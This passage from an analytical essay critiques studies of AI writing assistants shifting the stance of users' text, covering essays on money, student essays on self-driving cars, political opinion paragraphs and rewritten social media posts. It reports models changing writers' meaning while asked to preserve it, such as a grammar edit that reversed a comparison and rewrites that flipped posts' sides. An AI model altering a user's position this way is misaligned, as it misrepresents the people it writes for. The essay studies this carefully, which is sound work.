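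A random draw decided who had the assistant, so the unbiased comparison is between all 55 people who had it and the 45 who did not. The result depends on the light users, but the significance test for neutrality leaves them out. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, about 31 of the 55 essays (56%) would be neutral, compared with 42% in the control group. With 100 people, that 14-point gap would be too small to distinguish from chance (p ≈ 0.16).

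If selection explained the whole gap, access to the assistant would have made no difference to the overall share of neutral essays. About 23 of the 55 would then have written one, matching the control group's 42%. Since about 19 of those 23 would be heavy users, only 4 of the 28 light users, or 14%, could have written a neutral essay. Light users would therefore have to be far more opinionated than the control group. The study could test this because of the random draw, although the expected 14% is quite uncertain because the groups are small.

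The other measures suggest that the light users were not so unusual. They rated their essays much as the control group did, and their essays fell in a similar region of the embedding plot. This is only weak evidence against selection, because neither measure captures which side an essay took. It's quite possible that selection, qualified views and the assistant's tendency toward balance all contributed, but the labels alone can't show how much of the 29 points is due to each.

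### The same essays, edited by students and by models

The second experiment avoids self-selection because the researchers decided what happened to each essay. It uses ArgRewrite-v2, a set of 86 essays that university students wrote for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student received an expert's comments on the first draft and then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They also ran the models without the comments.

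The models received five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. These names are somewhat misleading. The prompt for "minimal" edits actually told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, so the loss of pronouns reported earlier for minimal edits is an effect of rewriting. When a grammar edit included the expert's comments, the model also received advice on claims, evidence and reasoning, which could lead to changes unrelated to grammar.

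In one embedding, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini, while the "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.347 and 0.240. In another embedding, whose distances aren't comparable with those in the first, grammar edits made without the expert's comments moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013. Adding the comments roughly tripled the shift for both models.

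On a plot of the embeddings, the students' revisions are short arrows pointing in many directions. The models' revisions are longer arrows that mostly point the same way, into a region with no human essays. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as a change in meaning, and say that the models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

### What an embedding shift can show

Parallel arrows are also what a pure change of style would produce. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an essay's embedding is the sum of a part that depends on its position *p* and a part that depends on its style *s*:

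E(p, s) = a(p) + b(s)

If a model keeps an essay's position but changes its style from s₀ to s₁, *a* cancels and the embedding moves by b(s₁) − b(s₀). If the original essays have similar styles and the model gives them all the same new one, this difference is about the same for every essay, whichever side it takes. The arrows will then be parallel, and they will end in a region without human essays if people don't write in the new style. Repeating the analysis with other embedding models, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, does not solve this problem, because those embeddings also depend on style.

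A push towards support would instead move essays that opposed self-driving cars further than essays that already favoured them, at least along the line that separates the two sides. Sorting the 86 essays by their original position and comparing the shifts would test for this. The plots are not well suited to showing it, because they reduce each embedding to the two dimensions in which the essays vary most. Those dimensions may mainly reflect whether a student or a chat assistant wrote the text.

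The emotion counts have a similar weakness, since an essay can describe the "promise" of self-driving cars and still oppose them. In their general revisions, the models used 37 to 54% more positive words, but also 24 to 38% more negative ones.

To find out whether the position changed, somebody has to read the essays. Abdulhai and colleagues do this for a number of examples, and their claim about support for self-driving cars comes from this qualitative reading. They give no count of how many of the 86 essays changed sides. One essay, which opens with a car accident on the night of a roommate's birthday, shows how much the instruction matters:

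| Version | Position on self-driving cars |
| --- | --- |
| Student's first draft | Wary of them; would not buy one |
| Student's own revision | Society should not popularize them |
| GPT-5-mini, grammar edit | Wary of them; would not buy one |
| GPT-5-mini, "minimal" edit | Wary of them; would not buy one |
| GPT-5-mini, general edit | Supports continued development and careful integration; would not buy one now |

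The general edit changed the position. In the first draft, the writer lists some benefits of self-driving cars but never expresses support for developing them, and a change of tone alone could not turn that list into support. The "minimal" edit rewrote most of the sentences and even added that the accident "has haunted me", but kept the writer's conclusion. An edit can therefore change much of an essay's wording without changing its position.

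The student's revision also changed the position, but in the opposite direction. It added a thesis against self-driving cars, with job losses among its reasons. Perhaps the expert had asked for a clearer argument, and the student and GPT-5-mini each wrote one for a different side. The student's revision is a useful baseline because it gives some idea of what position the writer would have taken without a model. A revision that stays faithful to the first draft may not match that position.

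The drift towards support doesn't match the neutrality in the first experiment, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the two trends as similar. In the first experiment, heavy users asked an older model to help answer an open question, and a judge model labelled the results. In this one, newer models edited essays that already had an argument, and the researchers read some of them. Assistants may well push text in different directions on different tasks. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted opinion paragraphs were more extreme.

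The clearest change of meaning in the experiment came when Claude Haiku, given the grammar instruction, edited a student's conclusion about self-driving cars. The student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for them, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison, so both versions can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly balanced.

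The rest of the edited sentence keeps the claim that America isn't ready but drops the "perhaps" and adds that this will hold only until the country can introduce the cars efficiently. This conclusion is firmer than the student's but more temporary, and it no longer follows from the reason. A judge that went by the conclusion would probably label both versions "against" and record no shift.

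## Opinion paragraphs that readers found more extreme

In a much larger experiment, described in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write about political questions and compared their paragraphs with versions by AI models. Human readers who didn't know that AI was involved thought the writers held more extreme opinions when they read the AI versions. This seems to contradict the neutral essays on money and happiness, but human readers also respond to style, and the writers in the two experiments had quite different tasks.

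### Two versions of each opinion

The writers matched the UK census on age, gender and race. Each received three propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100 that leaned left and right in equal numbers. One was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. The procedure for each proposition, in the summer of 2025, was as follows:

1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"), with 50 for ambivalence.
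2. The writer listed at least two key reasons for this opinion.
3. The writer expanded the reasons into a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote another paragraph from just one of these: the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph.
5. The writer edited the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

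The study randomly assigned which model wrote each paragraph and what material it worked from. Each AI version can also be compared with the same person's own paragraph on the same proposition. People with weak opinions therefore can't be overrepresented in the AI group, as they may have been among the heavy users in the money study. The main analysis left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, but Röttger and colleagues report that including them doesn't change the results.

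Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor, so readers were mainly scoring the models' wording. But writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, or a third of all cases, they said they preferred it because it better reflected their opinion.

Writers who left a paragraph unedited may not have checked and approved its position. The participants had little at stake, and people can easily let a paragraph pass when it is roughly right. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found in *Reactive Writers* that people who write with AI tend to evaluate its suggestions instead of forming their own ideas, and feel in control without noticing its influence. This finding applies less directly here, because the writers had already worked out an opinion and written it down.

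Warning the writers made no reliable difference either. In a second study of 669 new writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and had to acknowledge it before editing. They edited about as rarely as writers who saw no notice.

The AI text may also have changed the writers' opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that slanted autocomplete suggestions changed the attitudes people reported afterwards. A writer who approves an AI paragraph may therefore be approving a view that the paragraph helped to form. This doesn't affect the agreement rating from step 1, because the writers gave it before they saw any AI text.

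### What the readers saw

A separate group of 10,017 UK adults each read ten paragraphs and answered questions covering 29 attributes of the text and its writer. About ten people rated each paragraph. It was important that they not know whether AI had been used, because *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers consider a writer less trustworthy and less competent once they learn that AI was involved.

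These are some of the differences between the AI versions and the writers' own paragraphs:

| Attribute, rated from 0 to 100 | Effect of AI help |
| --- | --- |
| Extremity of political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confidence | +7.8 |
| Openness to changing one's mind | −0.8 |
| Clarity | +9.5 |
| Informativeness | +23.4 |
| Optimism | +9.6 |
| Anger | −3.7 |

Each figure is an average marginal effect, the average change in rating that a statistical model predicts when the AI version replaces the human one. All are statistically significant after a correction for testing 29 attributes.

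AI help had a modest effect on how extreme the paragraphs seemed, about a fifth the size of its effect on informativeness. Readers also found the same paragraphs friendlier and less angry, so "extreme" here doesn't mean hostile. They thought the writers were almost as open to persuasion as without AI help, which is weak evidence against the idea that it turned moderates into hardliners.

The effects were largest for writers whose own paragraphs scored low. For a writer at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence, AI help added 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 points at the 90th percentile. Chance must account for some of this difference, because with ten readers per paragraph, a very low score is partly bad luck, and the AI-assisted version's ratings will probably be closer to average. But a uniform style would also produce this pattern, because an assistant that makes everyone sound equally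 confident raises the score of a timid paragraph more than that of a bold one.

### What the model had to work from

The size of the distortion depended heavily on how much of the writer's own material the model received. Averaging the absolute size of the effects over the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale gives these figures:

| Input to the model | Average distortion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
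| List of reasons | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, with an instruction to improve it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, with an instruction to rewrite it | 4.8 |

These averages include attributes such as informativeness and optimism, so they don't show how the effect on extremity varied. Röttger and colleagues found that the effect on extremity was strongest when the model received the list of reasons.

A list of reasons doesn't show how much they matter to the writer. Suppose one resident rates her agreement with closing Mill Street at 60 and another rates his at 95. Both might list noise and children's safety, and a model given only those two reasons could not distinguish between the residents. It would also have no information about the first resident's reservations, because nobody asked her for any. If it then wrote a firm case for the closure, readers would be right to find the paragraph more extreme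 than her position. At least part of the effect in this condition is therefore probably a change of position, caused more by missing information than by the model's usual style.

A model given the full paragraph had the writer's reservations as well as the reasons. This condition is closest to ordinary editing, and style is a more plausible explanation for any distortion that remains. Style isn't the only plausible explanation, though, because models given a whole essay on self-driving cars sometimes changed its conclusion.

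### Do readers mistake confidence for extremity?

In the first Mill Street letter, the resident wrote "I think the council should close Mill Street to cars", which the assistant changed to "Closing Mill Street to cars is the right decision for the council" in the second. Both sentences support the closure without reservation, but the second sounds more certain. A reader scoring the writer's stance from 0 to 100 might well give the first letter 80 and the second 90.

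GPT-4o, the judge model, may have treated the impersonal prose of the essays on money as a sign of neutrality, whereas a human reader may see the same prose as a sign of conviction. A single change of style could therefore move the two scores in opposite directions even if the position stayed the same.

The ratings are compatible with such an error. Perceived extremity correlated with perceived confidence (0.60) and clarity (0.52). For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that ratings of extremity and confidence vary by about the same amount, and that they correlate only because readers infer extremity from confidence. The 7.8-point rise in confidence would then raise perceived extremity by about 0.60 × 7.8 = 4.7 points, slightly more than the 4.5 points in the study.

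That second assumption is too strong. People with extreme opinions probably do write more confidently, so some of the correlation should reflect a real connection between the two. Readers who like the ends of a slider will also tend to use them for several questions in a row, which links the ratings even if readers don't infer one from the other. The calculation shows only that sensitivity to style could be large enough to explain the result. A researcher would need paragraphs that differ in confidence but take exactly the same position to measure how sensitive the readers actually were.

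The effect matters to the writers even if style explains all of it. If neighbours read a woman's letter and conclude that she is a zealot, she has a problem whether or not the text supports that conclusion. Röttger and colleagues set out to measure perceptions, and the readers' ratings do that directly. But the +4.5 does not by itself show that AI help makes people *express* more extreme positions.

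A later experiment on persuasion doesn't settle the question either. Among 7,996 new readers, the AI versions moved opinions about 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's side than the human versions did. This advantage appeared for the paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most and disappeared for those where it had changed them least. But the researchers sorted the paragraphs by the average change across all 20 attributes, and informativeness changed far more than extremity, so the extra persuasion could easily come from better arguments.

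### More extreme than the writer's own paragraph, or than the writer?

Röttger and colleagues measure distortion against how readers perceived the writer's own paragraph, which may not have conveyed the writer's view accurately. If someone feels strongly about a proposal but writes about it vaguely, readers will probably place them near the middle. A clearer version would then raise perceived extremity by correcting the readers' mistake.

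Two invented writers show the difference:

| | Writer A | Writer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writer's own agreement rating | 85 | 65 |
| Readers' estimate from the writer's own paragraph | 70 | 70 |
| Readers' estimate from the AI version | 76 | 76 |
| Error without AI | 15 | 5 |
| Error with AI | 9 | 11 |

Both writers seem six points more extreme with AI help. This moves the readers' estimate closer to what writer A believes, but it misrepresents writer B. The average effect on extremity is the same for a group of As as for a group of Bs. The many writers who said that the AI version better reflected their opinion might be As, but they might also just have liked the prose.

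Some evidence counts against the kinder interpretation. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' perceptions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI help made the perceptions less accurate. However, their example is confidence, and they don't say in the article whether the comparison included stance. An assistant could easily mislead readers about how sure a writer is while conveying quite accurately how far the writer agrees with the proposal.

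The agreement ratings from step 1 allow the same comparison for stance. For each proposition, a researcher could measure the gap between the writer's rating and the readers' estimate for each version, and see which gap is larger. Even a clear difference would only show which version led readers closer to the writer's attitude, not whether they based their estimates on the position in the text or on its style.

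### A prompt that failed and a filter that worked

In a third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to remove the effect on extremity. They recruited 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, and gave the models only the lists of reasons, because that condition had shown the strongest effect. Without any intervention, readers found the AI versions 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own paragraphs.

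The researchers first tried adding 113 words to the model's instructions. The added words described the earlier finding, mentioned that most writers disliked the effect, and asked the model not to distort the writer's stance. The effect was then 6.2 points, a difference too small to rule out chance (p = 0.08). The prompt may have helped slightly, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

The model may have failed partly because it had no way to comply. Two reasons for closing a street don't indicate whether the writer's agreement is 60 or 95, so a model given only those reasons can't preserve that number. The failure might therefore be weak evidence about a prompt that accompanies a full paragraph, which shows the position the model has to keep.

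The second attempt, which the researchers call reranking, supplied an estimate of the missing information. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the ratings from the main study to make two predictors. One estimates the stance that readers will see in a given paragraph. The other looks at a writer's list of reasons and estimates the stance that readers would have seen in the paragraph the writer made from it. The assistant then wrote two sets of five candidate paragraphs, and a program chose among them by comparing their extremity with the target:

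δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

Here *s* is the predicted stance of the candidate and *t* is the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph. A positive δ means the candidate seems too extreme, and a negative δ means it seems too moderate. The program picks the candidate with the smallest w|δ|, where the weight *w* is 0.688 for positive δ and 0.448 otherwise. The weights are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of distortion.

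Suppose *t* is 70 and the program must choose between candidates at 74 and 65. The first is 4 points too extreme, so its penalty is 0.688 × 4 = 2.75. The second is 5 points too moderate, so its penalty is 0.448 × 5 = 2.24, and the program chooses it even though it is further from the target. Extremity is measured separately from direction, so a candidate at 30 would get no penalty, because it is as far from the middle as 70 but on the opposite side. However, a model that has just received reasons in favour is unlikely to write such a paragraph.

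Reranking cut the extremity effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 to 3.4 points. It also reduced the gains in confidence and clarity, which it did not target, by about 27% each. The more closely an attribute correlated with extremity, the more reranking tended to reduce the effect on it. The share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the qualities writers want are entangled with the ones they don't, because readers form their impressions of both together. This matters for measuring positions because the predictors were trained on readers' ratings. If readers mistook confident wording for extremity, the predictors would have learned to do the same. The fall in the extremity score therefore has two possible explanations. The program may have chosen vaguer and more tentative paragraphs that came no closer to the writer's position,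 or it may have chosen paragraphs with more moderate positions, which readers then found less confident.

A related weakness is that the target predicts how readers would have seen the writer's own paragraph, rather than how far the writer agrees with the proposition. If that paragraph understates the writer's opinion, as writer A's did, perfect reranking would reproduce the understatement.

### How the neutral essays and the extreme paragraphs can both be right

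The two experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain their results, and the first is probably the most important.

In the experiment on political paragraphs, the assistant almost always had a side to argue, because the propositions were specific and clear in stance and the model received the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph before it began. The question about money was open, and at least one heavy user never gave the assistant a side. The same model may write a tidy case for a side when given one and survey the considerations otherwise, so neither habit shows that assistants are "neutral" or "extreme" in general.

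The scorers also differed, and the Mill Street letters suggest that a judge model and a human reader could react to the same polished prose in opposite ways. If so, the contradiction would come partly from the scoring rather than the texts.

Even a perfect scorer could report both results, because the scales measure different things. Extremity is an average distance from the middle, whereas neutrality is the share of texts close to it. A three-label scale also can't register a change from mild support to strong support, which would count fully towards extremity. In this invented example, a text counts as neutral if its stance is within 10 points of the middle:

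| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts 5 points from the middle | 40 | 50 |
| Texts 20 points from the middle | 60 | 0 |
| Texts 35 points from the middle | 0 | 50 |
| Share of neutral texts | 40% | 50% |
| Average distance from the middle | 14 | 20 |

The assistant made most of the arguments in these 100 texts more extreme by strengthening them, and made a few more neutral by flattening them. Describing the texts only as "more extreme" or only as "more neutral" therefore leaves out part of the change.

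Finally, the heavy users in the money study had chosen to rely on the assistant, so undecided people may have been more common among them. The writers of the political paragraphs all got an AI version, and their preferences affected the selection only because versions they liked less than their own were excluded.

The choice of models is a less likely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount on average, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini, the model used for the essays on money, belongs to the same family as ChatGPT-4o. It could still behave differently, but the tasks differed much more than the models did.

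### Changing one thing at a time

The experiments differ in all these respects at once, so comparing their published results can't show which difference matters. Changing a single feature of one experiment could:

| Possible explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A declared side | In the political experiment, give the model only the topic, with no rating, reasons or paragraph | AI versions become more moderate than the writers' own |
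| The scorer | Have GPT-4o rate the same political paragraphs from 0 to 100 | GPT-4o finds the AI versions more moderate, although readers found them more extreme |
| The scale | Sort the readers' existing stance ratings into against, neutral and for | The neutral share rises with AI help, although average extremity also rises |
| Chosen use | In the money experiment, require everyone with access to let the assistant write the draft | The gap in neutrality shrinks |

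The tests of the scorer and the scale need no new participants, since Röttger and colleagues have released their data. The scorer test would be especially informative because GPT-4o and the readers would rate the same paragraphs. If their ratings showed different effects of AI help, a change of position could not explain the difference, and at least one set of ratings would have to reflect something else.

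The existing data also allow an initial check of whether declaring a side matters. Some writers must have rated their agreement close to 50, and when the model received only that rating, it had hardly any side to argue. If assistants become balanced when they have no side, these AI versions should sit near the middle, while those for writers at 20 or 80 should move towards the extremes. The analysis should measure direction as well as extremity, because a writer at exactly 50 can't appear any less extreme, so every reader error will look like polarization.

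Testing the effect of how people choose to use the assistant is harder. Requiring them to let it write the draft removes their choice about how much to use it, but they still decide what to ask for. They might paste in only the question, or they might declare a side by asking it to "argue that money can't buy happiness." Researchers could also randomly assign these opening requests to people who had already recorded an opinion. If the bare question produced neutral essays and the declared side produced extreme ones, the same assistant would have produced both findings in one experiment.

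## Social media posts scored by similarity to human examples

Tsirtsis and colleagues had language models rewrite social media posts, and the scores moved towards one side of each topic, for instance in favour of feminism and against atheism. This pattern differs from those of both the neutral essays and the extreme paragraphs. The scores came from a program that measured how closely each post resembled human posts for and against the topic, so anything that makes assistant writing resemble one side's posts will count as a shift of opinion.

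### What the models rewrote

The human texts came from two public collections that predate chat assistants. One contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from web pages about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Abortion is in both, so the collections cover 13 topics in total.

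Nine models rewrote the Twitter posts and turned the web sentences into new posts. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the ninth was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Their instructions were to be clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", and to write two or three sentences. For the Twitter posts, the request was worded in three ways, asking the model to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. Each model answered each wording five times, producing 15 versions of every text. Making a post more engaging means changing its style, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have changed the style somewhat.

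For each topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues sampled up to 200 texts on each side from those the scorer had classified correctly. Their main analysis leaves out rewrites that the scorer put on the opposite side from the original, because they reasoned that nobody would publish a rewrite that contradicted their own view. They report these "opinion flips" separately. The remaining shifts are often modest, but they could matter because, in the researchers' model of a social network, small biases grow as people influence one another.

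### From similarity to a score

The scorer works in five steps:

1. An embedding model turns every human text on a topic into a vector, with an instruction to classify its stance on that topic.
2. A program averages the vectors of the texts in favour, and separately those of the texts against.
3. The embedding model turns the new text into a vector, and the program computes its cosine similarity to each average. Call these similarities c₊ (in favour) and c₋ (against).
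4. The program converts the two similarities into a score between 0 ("against") and 1 ("in favour"):

   x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c₊ − c₋)/τ))

5. Five embedding models each produce a score in this way, and the final score is their average, weighted by accuracy.

A text equally similar to both averages scores 0.5. The temperature τ controls how steeply the score moves away from 0.5 as the two similarities diverge. Tsirtsis and colleagues set τ separately for each classifier, using 20 texts from each side.

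*x* is meant to represent the opinion in the text, but it is a classifier's confidence that the text is in favour of the target. A post's score can rise from 0.7 to 0.97 because the post supports the target more strongly, or only because it looks more like a typical supporting post.

The combined scorer identified the correct side for 90.1% of the web sentences and 86.6% of the Twitter posts. By topic, accuracy ranged from 81.6% for feminism to 93.4% for cloning. The best single classifier was nearly as accurate as all five together, at 90.1% and 86.2%, so the five probably make many of the same mistakes, which averaging does little to correct.

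These figures somewhat overstate the scorer's performance, because they cover the same texts that went into the averages. The effect could be large for climate change. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), which describes the Twitter collection, gives counts of only about 26 posts against the statement "Climate change is a real concern" and about 335 in favour. Given those counts, the scorer's reported accuracy (92.0%) and macro F1 (0.798) are possible only if it got all 26 opposing posts right and misread 29 supporting posts as opposing. More than half of the posts it called "against" were therefore in favour, and it may have got all 26 opposing posts right partly because each had helped to form the "against" average.

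### Which way the scores moved

With gemma-3-12b-it, an open-weight model from Google, scores for the Twitter posts moved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and all six shifts were statistically significant. Most of the other models showed similar patterns, though some individual shifts were not significant. Among the web sentences, the clearest shift towards "against" was on the death penalty.

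The flips show the same pattern more starkly. These are the percentages of rewrites that the scorer put on the opposite side from the original:

| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it, against to for | gemma-3-12b-it, for to against | gpt-5.6-luna, against to for | gpt-5.6-luna, for to against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion (Twitter) | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
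| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Gun control (web) | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty (web) | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

Random scoring errors can't explain the figures for feminism. The same calculation as for climate change, using the reported accuracy and F1, shows that the scorer misreads about 24% of human posts in favour of feminism and 15% of those against. If rewriting only scrambled the wording, flips from "for" to "against" should be at least as common as flips the other way, but with gemma-3-12b-it they were about 145 times rarer. This one-sided shift could reflect a change of position, an effect of style, or both.

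The same scorer rated both models, so gemma-3-12b-it's rewrites must differ from gpt-5.6-luna's in some way that affects the scores. But the gap doesn't show whether one model changes positions more often or imposes a stronger style, as van Nuenen's comparison of three assistants would suggest. On atheism, gpt-5.6-luna's few flips even lean the other way.

In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a public summary of the work, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) write that the models "consistently changed the direction of social media posts". "Direction" here means the direction in which the score moved, so a supporting post that becomes more supportive counts. A reader could easily think the posts changed sides, but the researchers excluded any that did, according to the scorer, from the main analysis.

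Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write its own statement on each topic. The scores of these statements correlated moderately with the shifts in rewritten posts (r = 0.41), which they interpret as the model's opinion influencing its edits. But the same scorer rated the statements and the rewrites, so if assistant style raises the score on a topic, it can raise both and produce some of the correlation. Neither explanation fits atheism neatly, because the models' own statements scored as favourable to atheism while their rewrites usually shifted posts against it.

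### How style alone could move both sides

The artefact described below follows from the formula for the score and one assumption about embeddings. Tsirtsis and colleagues don't derive it, and their experiment doesn't measure its size.

Scale the text's vector *u* and the two averages *m₊* and *m₋* to length 1. Each cosine similarity is then a dot product, and rearranging the formula gives

ln(x / (1 − x)) = u · (m₊ − m₋) / τ.

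The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 0.5, positive above 0.5 and negative below it. The right side measures how far the text lies along the line from the "against" average to the "in favour" average.

Now assume, as with the essays on self-driving cars, that assistant style adds roughly the same displacement *d* to every text's vector. Ignoring a small change in the vector's length, the log-odds after rewriting are

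(u + d) · (m₊ − m₋) / τ = u · (m₊ − m₋) / τ + d · (m₊ − m₋) / τ.

The last term doesn't contain *u*, so it is the same for supporters and opponents. It raises every post's score if *d* points partly towards the "in favour" average and lowers every score if *d* points partly towards the "against" average, even though nobody's position has changed. The averages differ between topics, so a single assistant style could raise scores on feminism and lower them on atheism.

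Take four invented posts about closing Mill Street, with τ = 0.02. Suppose the assistant's style raises a post's similarity to the "in favour" average by 0.03 and its similarity to the "against" average by 0.01:

| Post | c₊ and c₋ before | Score before | c₊ and c₋ after | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmly for | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.63, 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Mildly for | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62, 0.59 | 0.82 |
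| Mildly against | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Firmly against | 0.57, 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.38 |

The average score rises by 0.19. Half of the opposing posts flip but none of the supporting ones do, matching the lopsided pattern in the real results for feminism. Leaving out the flip, as the main analysis would, lowers the average rise only to 0.17. The similarities barely change, but a small τ turns a relative change of 0.02 into a large change in score.

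The statistical analysis would not remove this artefact. It estimates the average shift across both sides while allowing supporting and opposing posts to shift by different amounts. If an assistant made every post more extreme, supporters' scores would rise, opponents' would fall, and the two shifts would largely cancel. A constant shift in all posts' scores would not cancel, so it would appear in the results as directional bias.

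### Is the displacement anything like constant?

Research on search engines provides good evidence for part of the assumption. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared human passages with model-written versions meant to have the same meaning, subtracting the embedding of each human passage from that of the model's version. The differences pointed in similar directions much more often than random vectors would, within and across 14 datasets, and several retrieval models showed a similar pattern.

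They then removed that shared direction from the embeddings of five retrieval models that tended to rank model-written passages above human ones. On five of the datasets, the average preference fell to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the model. So the shared direction affected the rankings, but in most models it was clearly not the only cause.

The experiment did not test the scorer that Tsirtsis and colleagues built. They used five much larger embedding models with instructions to attend to stance, which may reduce the influence of style. "Similar direction" is also a weaker claim than "same displacement", and Huang and colleagues avoid calling the difference purely stylistic.

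A shared displacement would distort stance scores only if it pointed partly along the line between the two sides. In the retrieval models, it did point along the line from irrelevant passages to relevant ones. Huang and colleagues trace this to training data in which the relevant passages tend to be more fluent, as model-written passages also are. Something similar would happen with stance if, for example, supporters of feminism in the Twitter collection wrote more polished posts than opponents did.

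### Why atheism might be the exception

The two sides' posts could also differ in tone. Mohammad and colleagues had people label the Twitter posts for positive or negative language as well as for stance, on every topic except Donald Trump. About 60% of the posts on atheism used positive language, while posts on the other four topics were mostly negative. Annotators could also infer opposition from support for something else, and 46% of the atheism posts expressed an opinion about something other than atheism. The "against" average for atheism is therefore probably close to an average of warm religious posts.

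If assistants make short posts warmer, posts about atheism would move closer to the "against" average, while posts on topics where opponents are mostly angry would move further from it. The same change in tone could therefore explain both the general rule and its exception.

However, *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey of the field, reports only a weak link between sentiment and stance in this collection, with a Cramér's V of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But this figure pools all the topics, so positive language in posts opposing atheism could offset positive language in posts supporting other topics.

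Mohammad and colleagues' results for separate topics are more informative. They guessed each post's stance from its human-labelled tone alone, choosing for each topic whichever rule worked better: positive means "for", or positive means "against". They compared this with a classifier trained on short sequences of words and characters. The scores are the average F1 for the two sides, out of 100:

| Topic | Tone alone | Trained classifier |
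| --- | --- | --- |
| Atheism | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Feminism | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| Hillary Clinton | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Abortion | 41.3 | 66.4 |
| Climate change | 34.3 | 42.4 |

Tone predicted stance as well as the classifier did on atheism, feminism and Clinton, so a warmer style could plausibly shift scores on those topics. Tone predicted stance poorly on climate change, but gemma-3-12b-it still flipped 56.7% of the opposing posts. I would look for a different explanation there, such as models actually reversing what people wrote.

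### What the checks rule out

Tsirtsis and colleagues were concerned that a scorer built from single sentences might fail on social media posts, so they tested this on abortion, the topic both collections share. Using averages built from web sentences, they identified the correct side for 84.4% of the Twitter posts, compared with 87.6% using averages built from the posts themselves. For web sentences, accuracy was 83.2% with averages built from Twitter posts and 83.8% with averages built from web sentences.

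This is reassuring about format, but people wrote the texts in both collections. The test includes no text in assistant style, so it can't show whether that style affects scores.

A scorer can also shift towards one side with little change in overall accuracy. Changing the averages lowered accuracy by three points, but the errors tilted noticeably towards "against", even though the test involved no AI. Calculated from the reported F1 scores and the number of posts on each side, the share of pro-choice posts that the scorer misread rose from about 11% to 20%, while the share of misread pro-life posts rose only from 13% to 14%. Part of the difference may arise because the original averages included the posts being scored.

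Another check varied the political view in gemma-3-12b-it's instructions in seven steps, from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", with no view stated at the middle step. As the instruction became more liberal, posts about Clinton moved further in her favour and posts about Trump moved the opposite way. As it became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

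Tsirtsis and colleagues take this as additional evidence that the measured biases are not artefacts of the scorer. It does show that the scorer responds to real slant, since a scorer that tracked only commas and word length would have failed. But a constant error in the scores would be present at all seven steps and leave the differences between them intact. The check therefore supports the claim that one instruction produces more slant than another. It can't show that the ordinary instruction produces any, because that depends on which score corresponds to no slant.

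Repeating the main analysis with the flips included led to the same conclusions, so the result does not depend on excluding them. However, the flips come from the same scorer as the shifts, so any artefact in the shifts would affect the flips too.

### Posts that changed sides and posts that only changed scores

Some of the flips are certainly real. Tsirtsis and colleagues publish pairs of originals and rewrites with their scores, and anyone can read them and judge the positions:

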